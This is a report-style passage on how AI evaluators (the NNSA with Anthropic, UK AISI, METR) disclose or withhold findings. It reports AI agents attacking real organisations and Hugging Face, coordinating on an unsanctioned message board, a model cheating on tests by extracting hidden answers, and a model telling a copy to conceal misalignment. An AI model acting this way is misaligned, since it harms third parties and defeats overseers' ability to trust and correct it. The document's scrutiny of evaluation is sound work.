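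Anthropic called the results preliminary. It then deployed the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, where it did produce false positives. When the Middle East was in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that only discussed current events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify them as harmless. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, because the test scores alone would have made the classifier look better.

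Anthropic also said that the classifier had caught concerning content in real use. Its one specific example involved its own red-teamers, who were sending alarming prompts and didn't know the classifier was running. This is a fair blind test of whether the classifier works in the live product, but it doesn't show that the classifier has ever caught a real proliferator. Anthropic gave no detection rate, false-positive rate or count of flagged conversations for real traffic.

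### What has to be taken on trust

Outsiders can be confident that the partnership existed, because NNSA officials discussed it publicly. They can also check that the published percentages are consistent with each other and see that Anthropic admitted to some false positives.

Outside researchers can do little to verify the findings because the prompts, the indicators and the classifier are all private. A researcher could send Claude nuclear questions, but would not know whether the classifier was monitoring that conversation, or which safeguard was responsible if Claude refused. A serious attempt to elicit nuclear information from Claude could also produce restricted data, so the law that stops Anthropic from publishing also makes replication risky for anyone else.

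For the rest, readers must rely on the word of Anthropic or the NNSA that the red-teaming was thorough, that the indicators captured what it found, that the agency agreed with the labels, and that the classifier performs well in use. The NNSA's involvement makes the labels more credible, since its specialists know the subject and Anthropic's staff mostly cannot. It adds less credibility to the claims about real traffic, because Anthropic judged those itself.

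Some of these gaps have nothing to do with the Atomic Energy Act. Anthropic could probably have published the following without disclosing anything about weapons:

- which versions of Claude the NNSA tested, and whether they were reduced-safeguard models
- whether any result delayed a release or changed a model
- the number of benign prompts in the test set, and whether the final prompts were new
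- how many real conversations the classifier flagged, and how many of those turned out to be harmless on review
- whether the NNSA reviewed the company's post before publication, and whether it asked for cuts

The NNSA might object to one or two of these items, but Anthropic could then disclose the objection. The last item would be especially useful because readers would know whether the agency had edited the company's account.

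### Was there a risk to begin with?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* reports that she called the promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier has nothing to protect.

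The argument is stronger against some risks than others. Claude cannot repeat a classified document it has never seen. But Phillips and Morland had no such documents either, and the government still thought that what they assembled was dangerous enough to suppress. A model could in principle do the same kind of assembly. The NNSA's year of red-teaming is the best evidence on whether Claude can do it well enough to matter, but the public can't see the results, which could settle the dispute.

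Their examples can also support the critics. If an undergraduate could produce a design from public sources in 1976, a chatbot that does so may not add much to the danger. Phillips himself concluded that governments should guard plutonium more carefully. Zhang and Henderson similarly ask whether restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people can get models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets.

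Anthropic defends the project by arguing that nuclear information is too sensitive for a private company to evaluate the risk alone, and that a system that can't tell harmless nuclear conversations from dangerous ones will either refuse legitimate coursework or help the wrong person. An NNSA official told Axios in 2024 that there was "a national security imperative" to test whether AI could generate outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. These are good reasons to run the tests, and a filter can be a reasonable precaution before anyone has shown that the danger exists. But they don't address the complaint that the public can't judge how large the danger was or how much the filter reduced it.

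Anthropic also stood to gain from the agency's endorsement. Six days after announcing the classifier, Anthropic (2025) introduced a national security advisory council that included former Energy Department leaders and was meant partly to deepen the company's partnerships with government. Later, when Anthropic was seeking to expand its arrangements with the department, its *Genesis Mission partnership* listed the classifier among their past projects. The department was already a customer. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* describes a deployment to about 10,000 staff at a laboratory whose research includes nuclear deterrence.

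None of this shows that Anthropic exaggerated the risk or that the NNSA was too lenient. Any company would mention a successful project to a potential customer. But a customer without the right clearance can't inspect the red-teaming either, so it has to rely largely on the agency's name. The NNSA also has an interest in the project looking successful, because it helped build the classifier whose labels it checked.

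### After the ban on Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in a dispute over military uses of Claude (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety dispute*, 2026). The president gave agencies six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson then said the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

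It is unclear what happened to the nuclear work after that, because neither side appears to have announced the outcome of the review. Other agencies had access to Mythos Preview in April, so the order did not end all government testing of Anthropic's models, but the NNSA may have been treated differently. An unrelated dispute put the work in doubt, and any safety arrangement that depends on one agency's goodwill has the same weakness.

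Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the NNSA, but it would have a harder time replacing the specialists who can tell whether a newer model has learned something earlier ones did not know. If the red-teaming has stopped, the scores from August 2025 describe a safeguard built around what government experts learned from much older versions of Claude, and a reader could not tell from the scores that the red-teaming had stopped.

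It is also unclear whether any other developer has adopted the classifier. Anthropic promised in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a blueprint for "any AI developer". That is too optimistic for developers that release their model weights, because users who run a model on their own computers can run it without the classifier. Zhang and Henderson add that private conversations with the government may work for a handful of big labs, but smaller ones need a clear public process for having their models evaluated. The published scores do little to help a small developer find out whether its own model has a problem, which is the first thing it needs to know.

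## What does the UK AI Security Institute publish, and what does it withhold?

UK AISI kept publishing results on particular models after CAISI stopped doing so in the summer of 2026. Between April and December it released reports on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and some of the reports embarrassed the companies. It depended on those companies for access, and for part of the autumn it also depended on the White House.

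### Access by goodwill

UK AISI cannot require a developer to share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on the labs' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. The institute also has no power over releases. In an early statement of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) called itself "a secondary check" and disclaimed responsibility for what companies decide after hearing its results.

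The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff are civil servants working under ministers. The public funds it, and no developer does, but nothing in that structure would stop a minister from withholding a report.

The institute also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the institute has built a series of harder hacking tests since April in consultation with the NCSC. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the NCSC helped review the security of the simulated network in the hardest test, Zero Energy, and published advice to British organisations alongside the results. The UK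 government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* adds that the institute's findings inform its dealings with AI companies, "national security partners" and foreign counterparts.

These ties probably improve the tests, because the institute can use secret knowledge of real attackers that an independent evaluator lacks. They also mean more people might ask the institute to keep a result quiet, and the public would not normally hear of such a request.

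### What the memoranda leave out

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published its memoranda with three developers, while the American government has not published its testing agreements. Most of the text in DSIT's memoranda is about subjects other than testing.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) sets out plans to explore how AI could help citizens use government services and to continue the parties' research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers infrastructure, the use of AI in areas such as justice and defence, and a possible new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. Google DeepMind went further in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025),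 promising the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" under a 36-month arrangement.

None of the three memoranda specifies what the institute must keep confidential, whether it may publish its findings, or who owns the resulting tests and research. The Google DeepMind memorandum's data clause covers only privacy law and personal information. Another clause is meant to keep the partnership from helping or hurting the company in government procurement.

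All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, so they would be a weak basis for a duty of secrecy. But each is "without prejudice" to binding agreements. If the institute has signed nondisclosure agreements or granted publication review, the terms are probably in separate contracts. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that the institute had "long-standing arrangements" to test models from the major developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Those arrangements do not appear to be public.

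Intellectual property matters most in joint research. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces a separate research memorandum that provides for shared data and joint publications. In scientific publishing, all co-authors normally have to approve a paper before it appears, which gives the developer a say over part of what the institute publishes.

Anyone can request these agreements under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, because the institute is part of a government department. There seems to be no public record of such a request, and so no refusal showing which exemptions officials rely on. They would probably first cite those for confidential information and commercial interests. Another exemption covers information that GCHQ supplied or that relates to it, and officials can apply it without weighing the public interest in disclosure. This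 could let them withhold much of the file on a test that the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, helped to design. Protect Democracy's lawsuit in Washington has produced an index of withheld records, but Britain seems to have no equivalent.

### The publication rules

The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, gave its clearest public rule on publication in February 2024, three months after its launch. It said that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security-related information. It keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent people from manipulating the tests.

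This rule would be almost impossible to break, because a select portion could be most of the results or very few of them, and the institute did not define "sensitive". If the institute doesn't publish a report, readers have no standard for judging whether it has broken the rule.

Developers get the results first, before they release the model. The institute does not appear to have published any rule on whether a developer may then comment on a draft, ask for cuts or block a report. Letting developers correct mistakes would make the reports more accurate, but letting them block reports would make the reports much less useful.

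The AI Security Institute may also withhold some findings from developers. In its early lessons from testing, it said it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might bear on national security. It has not said publicly who decides what to tell developers, which could be the director, a more senior official or a minister.

One internal practice offers some protection. Before the institute receives a model, it writes down and approves its methods, a draft of the report and the kind of headline claims it expects to make. If staff later dropped a test because the result was awkward, their colleagues could see that it was missing. The institute does not seem to publish these plans, so outsiders could not check.

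The institute has also left some of the reporting to the companies. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, it directed readers to Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of weaknesses that government testers had found in their products. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests. There is no obvious public list of them, so it is hard to know how many the developers fixed before release.

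### Four reports from 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, and UK AISI published an evaluation of the model's hacking ability the same month. The model solved 73 percent of expert-level challenges, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

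When the institute later evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it compared the model with Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6 percent. The lower figure for Mythos may reflect a different set of tasks.

The August report described how AI agents attempting a cybersecurity challenge in late July took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The AI Security Institute counted 19 such actions, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its misuse filters, took the other two. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm, according to a passage from its technical paper that the software developer Simon Willison quotes.

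The institute said that it contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. That is true as far as anyone knows, but it gives a more favorable impression than the technical paper, which dates the activity to between July 25 and 28. Because the institute published both the response time and the dates, a careful reader could work out that the agents may have been active for days before anyone noticed.

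On September 28 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target depends on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

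This finding was especially useful because it contrasted with other evidence. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, describes another simulation, apparently OpenAI's own, in which Astra drew 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks and Sol drew 73. Someone who saw only those figures would conclude that the newer model behaved better. Socket seems to have discussed the institute's test in early September, so part of the finding was public before the institute published its own report.

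On December 1 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the Zero Energy network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute wrote that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It was explaining that a test can only show the least that a model can do, though out of context the quote could be read as an admission of secrecy.

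The table compares the four reports. In the September entry, the date Astra's release began comes from AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Report | From test to publication | Unwelcome to the developer? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | probably under a month, since Infosecurity Magazine also dates the test to April | not very: Anthropic was already holding the model back because of its hacking ability | any results outside hacking |
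| Unsanctioned actions (August) | between four days and five weeks | yes, for Anthropic above all | how the versions on sale would behave |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | at least 25 days, because the institute tested it before release began on September 3 | yes | how often the model would attack with OpenAI's cyber filters on |
| Zero Energy (December) | unclear | partly: the result is alarming, but it also advertises the models' skill | how much the models could help a human attacker, and whether human defenders would have stopped them |

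It is also unclear whether the developers saw drafts of these reports or asked for changes. The institute published its full account of the September finding more than three weeks after customers began to get Astra, too late to inform the earliest decisions about using the model.

### Does publishing bad news show independence?

The August report is good evidence that UK AISI can publish against its own interest. The institute named two companies whose cooperation it needs and disclosed that its test had exposed strangers to attack. It asked readers to treat the incident with "caution and nuance", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, but it did not play down the numbers. However, silence might have been risky, because the agents had contacted at least one person outside the institute and the story could have come out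 anyway.

The timing of the September report is also impressive, because it appeared four days after Politico revealed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute. An organisation that shaped its findings to protect its access would have had a strong reason to wait. But some of the finding was already public, so publishing the rest probably lost the institute less goodwill than a complete surprise would have.

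Publishing high scores on hacking tests is weaker evidence of the institute's independence. A developer may dislike the headlines, but they also advertise to customers that its model is very capable. The scores help the institute by showing why Britain needs a testing body, and they help the NCSC, which used the Zero Energy results to urge organisations to improve their defences. To its credit, the institute published many of that test's limitations, including a network error that gave the models an easier start than intended. It would find it harder to report that a danger was exaggerated, or that a safeguard ministers had praised did not work.

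Sceptics can also point out that outsiders don't know what else the institute found. If it tested 20 models before release and reported on five, the worst result could be among the other 15, even if all five reports were unflattering. All four reports in the table concern hacking, but the institute's remit also includes chemical and biological weapons, where security officials would have more reason to object to publication.

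The four reports are reasonable evidence against routine censorship by developers. If developers had a general veto and used it to protect their reputations, the August and September reports would probably not exist in this form. The reports are much weaker evidence against censorship by the British state, because none of the findings embarrassed the security agencies and some supported the agencies' message. Sceptics also rightly note that four reports cannot show how much the institute withholds.

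### Criticism from Parliament and others

In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute as part of an inquiry into AI and work. The institute did not confirm a meeting for almost two months, then proposed a date when members would be away. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told de Zoete, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). The delay may have been poor administration rather than evasion, but it matters because ministers oversee the institute in private, and Parliament is one of the few bodies that could question it in public about what it withholds.

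The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, three days before Byrne's letter (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The chair asked for an update on recent incidents, starting with the OpenAI agents that escaped their test limits in July.

De Zoete wrote to Byrne in September about a different worry, that Anthropic had not given the institute its new Mythos 5.1 model. He acknowledged this, but said that no organisation outside the United States had received the model and that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. He wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry, as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This answers the charge that the institute had lost its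 access altogether, but does not address the underlying problem that a developer can leave the institute out whenever it likes.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should rely less on privileged access. They propose that it research ways to verify claims about AI systems and help build a British industry of testing firms. This work would give the institute something to publish that no developer could withhold, but it would not replace tests of unreleased models.

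The institute's own directors conceded part of the critics' case in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), published on November 30. According to a summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia, they warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some, so governments could learn late what these systems can do. Much of the letter's evidence came from developers' internal figures. The institute plans to respond with draft voluntary standards, including some on the transparency of automated research, which would again depend on the companies' goodwill.

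### Can Washington keep models from the institute?

Until the autumn of 2026, the institute's access seemed to depend mainly on developers. In June, a government minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). On September 1, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

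There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating for the August report on Mythos 5, although the launch came soon after it. American policy is a more likely explanation. On September 24 Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official said the policy applied to every new frontier model and was meant to secure American systems first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

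British testers had access to GPT-6 Astra before its release, so even if the policy covered every model, it did not always shut the institute out. The Americans may simply have had access first. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. When ITPro asked the institute about the request, a spokesperson did not answer the question and said instead that the institute was continuing to work closely with the US government and leading companies.

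The dispute ended, at least for now, on October 12, when Narayan announced that the institute would be able to test the most powerful models before release. He said it was already evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

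It is still unclear whether the unpublished US framework restricts sharing with the UK. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported in August that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments could count as "trusted partners", and that the UK had not responded to repeated questions. The day after Narayan's announcement, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments as unresolved. The White House request to the two companies could have been part of the framework, or a separate instruction that officials have since withdrawn.

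Even if UK AISI qualifies as a trusted partner, the American government's head start of up to 30 days might leave British testers little time before the public launch. The administration also has stronger tools, and earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes an export control directive as a direct expression of Washington's power over AI labs.

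Some of the answer may be in the 28 messages about trusted partners that the US government is withholding from Protect Democracy. Officials sent them over a period that includes the launches of Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

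## What do independent evaluators accept in exchange for access?

Independent evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. In return, they agree to keep the developer's secrets and sometimes to let it review what they write. Deeper access has tended to come with more developer control over the published report, because a developer that shares the model's private reasoning or the records of a security incident has more secrets to protect than one that shares only the product its customers will get.

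Most of the evidence on this question comes from METR, which explains its terms in enough detail for outsiders to examine them. According to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), Apollo specialises in tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. Their protections may be stronger or weaker than METR's, and METR's rules on payment and publication may not apply to them.

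### METR's money and its rules on secrecy

METR is a charity under US tax law, incorporated in Delaware, according to its *Privacy Notice*. Most of its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals. METR states on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments. It thus avoids the conflict of interest that an evaluator would have if it charged developers for each test.

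METR accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for the use of their models. Free tokens for testing the donor's own unreleased model are hard to object to, since the evaluator has no other way to run the test. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, which is closer to a donation because METR would otherwise have to pay for them.

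METR has tightened its rules on donors. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She gave this as one example of why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company.

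METR's staff also accept limits on what they say in public. Under the policy in *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), METR tells staff not to draw on non-public information when commenting on developers. It also asks them to avoid sweeping remarks outside official communications, such as saying that no lab has anything close to a certain capability. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also sorts information into six levels of sensitivity. Only the researchers who work on an unreleased model may know whose it is, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda".

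Developers are right to require these precautions before sharing a model, but the precautions keep some of the best-informed people out of everyday public debate about what unreleased models can do. The policy also warns staff against confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, because a listener could then work out by elimination what it does have access to. If a developer stopped giving METR access, staff who followed this rule would not mention it in conversation, and outsiders might not notice for some time.

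### OpenAI's right to approve METR's reports

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* called the evaluation "a big step forward", partly because METR could use another AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions meant to establish whether the test results could be misleading. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, Barnes said the increased access had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than METR had managed with earlier models.

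In exchange, METR let OpenAI review the report before publication, and disclosed this in a "note on independence". Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, later listed what METR had removed: details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI on August 1. He wrote that the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

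METR attached similar but more detailed notes to its reports on two later OpenAI models. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post" because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR (2026) used the same wording in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Both times, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR said it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat either evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

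METR has worked on other terms too. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes its first pilots, on GPT-4 and Claude, as informal exercises that gave METR no right to share its findings outside the companies. For its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. The companies decided which evidence METR could disclose, but METR said they had no editorial control. OpenAI agreed to different terms again for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the attack on Hugging Face.

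| METR's work | What METR could see | The developer's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots with GPT-4 and Claude (2023) | less than METR thought a proper evaluation needed | METR had no right to disclose findings outside the companies |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | the model's reasoning, answers to a checklist | OpenAI reviewed the report and METR cut some details |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | the models' reasoning, confidential answers from OpenAI | OpenAI had to approve the report and could block conclusions that depended on non-public information |
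| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | internal models and non-public evidence at four companies | the companies chose which non-public evidence METR could disclose |
| Hugging Face investigation (August 2026) | about 1,300 agent transcripts and a dump of the agents' messages | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the scope and terms |

The terms have improved since 2023, but not steadily. A month after four companies had accepted a report over which they had no editorial control, OpenAI again had the right to block some of METR's conclusions. That right may matter less than it seems, because a company can also withhold the evidence for a conclusion, which can leave readers with no reason to believe it.

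OpenAI could block conclusions that relied on the model's raw reasoning, the version without safeguards or the company's private answers, none of which outsiders can check. METR was free to publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that had since become public, so OpenAI could not have suppressed scores from a model already on sale.

To interpret its scores for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurances that the company had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant capabilities or directly trained it to hide misaligned reasoning. METR published a summary of these assurances and assumed they were true, but said it had not verified them. It also forecast that, over the next six months, OpenAI's models would probably still fail more than half the time at tasks that take a human expert more than 20 hours. METR based this forecast partly on confidential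 information from OpenAI, so readers cannot see all the reasons for it.

There is some evidence that OpenAI did not use its approval to protect its image. METR reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The cheating made METR's main measurement, the length of task a model can complete half the time, almost useless. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

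OpenAI could not have hidden those results for long, since METR could have repeated the tests on the public model. METR's account of incidents inside OpenAI is better evidence. OpenAI told METR privately that the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and let METR publish this even though it could probably have refused.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked on the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

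OpenAI limited the team's investigation to events between June 26 and July 13. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but both were out of scope. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark the agents were working on had contributed to their behaviour.

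The seventh question was worth asking, even though it could have shifted some blame from OpenAI to the benchmark's creators. The creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and METR found that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The omissions are a bigger problem, because METR could describe what the agents did in great detail but could not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI was likely to prevent it next time.

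METR also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure, so it had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, that OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on July 6, and that METR was not missing any critical steps from the days before that. About 95 percent of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model that METR could not query. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either.

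METR could test some of the evidence itself. It picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them, and concluded that its dataset covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. But the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up 5 percent of the attackers. The team said it could not rule out that the model had lied.

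OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR's private report included more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Such statements take little effort and are useful because if METR had been unable to make one honestly, readers would have had reason to be suspicious even without knowing what was missing.

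METR also edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after feedback from OpenAI. Two months earlier, it had said that OpenAI's review of the Sol report changed neither conclusions nor tone. Some of the new edits may only have made the report fairer or easier to read, but readers cannot tell because they have not seen the earlier draft.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where METR's team also posted *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, praised the team but criticised the terms. One called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because METR's access to future incidents was "entirely dependent on OpenAI's goodwill". I̶t̶

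 is true that METR cannot make OpenAI cooperate, but the report contains findings that damaged the company, and METR disclosed most of the limits that its critics complained about. OpenAI also responded to METR's private complaints about missing data. It had planned a single two-day visit, with about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler and more complete search.

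### How much time and access do outsiders get?

Six days is short for an incident of this size. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of the events and their causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Routine tests are often rushed too. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nominally took two weeks. METR received an early version on November 4 and another on November 7, which OpenAI confirmed as the final one on November 11. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this version and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. METR could also see the model's reasoning only through a connection with no guarantee that OpenAI would delete the data, so OpenAI may have been able to keep a record of those tests.

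*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside testers still work through an interface to the model and never see the systems around it. This is a growing problem because many recent incidents happened inside the companies. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first "embedded" assessment of a frontier developer, in which the evaluator gets access similar to an employee's. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting more.

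Developers have real security reasons for caution. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote their paper for a task force at RUSI, which held three workshops in late 2025 with evaluators, developers and security specialists. Hurel and colleagues identify seven risks of outside access:

- theft of the model
- leaks of enough knowledge about its training for someone to build a similar one
- tampering with the model
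- attacks that bypass its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- theft of an evaluator's login details
- access that stays open after the work has finished

The risks grow with the depth of access. An evaluator who can only send questions to a model holds little worth stealing, although someone with that evaluator's login could use the answers to train an imitation. If an evaluator can read the model's weights, the whole model could leak. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

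LLaMA is the most relevant of the task force's examples. Most of the others involve criminals, business software or contractors, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in presenting access as dangerous. Even so, Hurel and colleagues recommend security measures suited to each kind of test rather than blanket restrictions. Their arguments justify controls on logins, computers and copies of the model. They provide much less justification for a short testing window, and none for letting a developer block a conclusion that contains no sensitive detail.

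### What a harsh report can cost

A developer can influence an evaluator through its control over access, without making any threats. OpenAI decides whether METR will see its next model, for how long, and which questions METR may investigate. METR can test released models without permission, and sometimes does. In its list of assessments from March 2023 to April 2025, seven of the nine entries were partnerships with developers, and the other two covered DeepSeek models that anyone could download. METR needs an invitation to study unreleased models or the records of an incident, and much of its value to donors and the public comes from that work.

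An evaluator that annoys a developer therefore risks losing future access, though no contract states this risk. Being slightly too lenient is much less risky, because readers cannot see what a tougher report would have contained. Laws that require outside testing may not change these incentives. Illinois now requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to Charnock and colleagues, but a developer that hires its own auditor can choose a different one the next year.

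The best direct evidence comes from a footnote in the Hugging Face report. METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that the team knew its investigation might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. METR said these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

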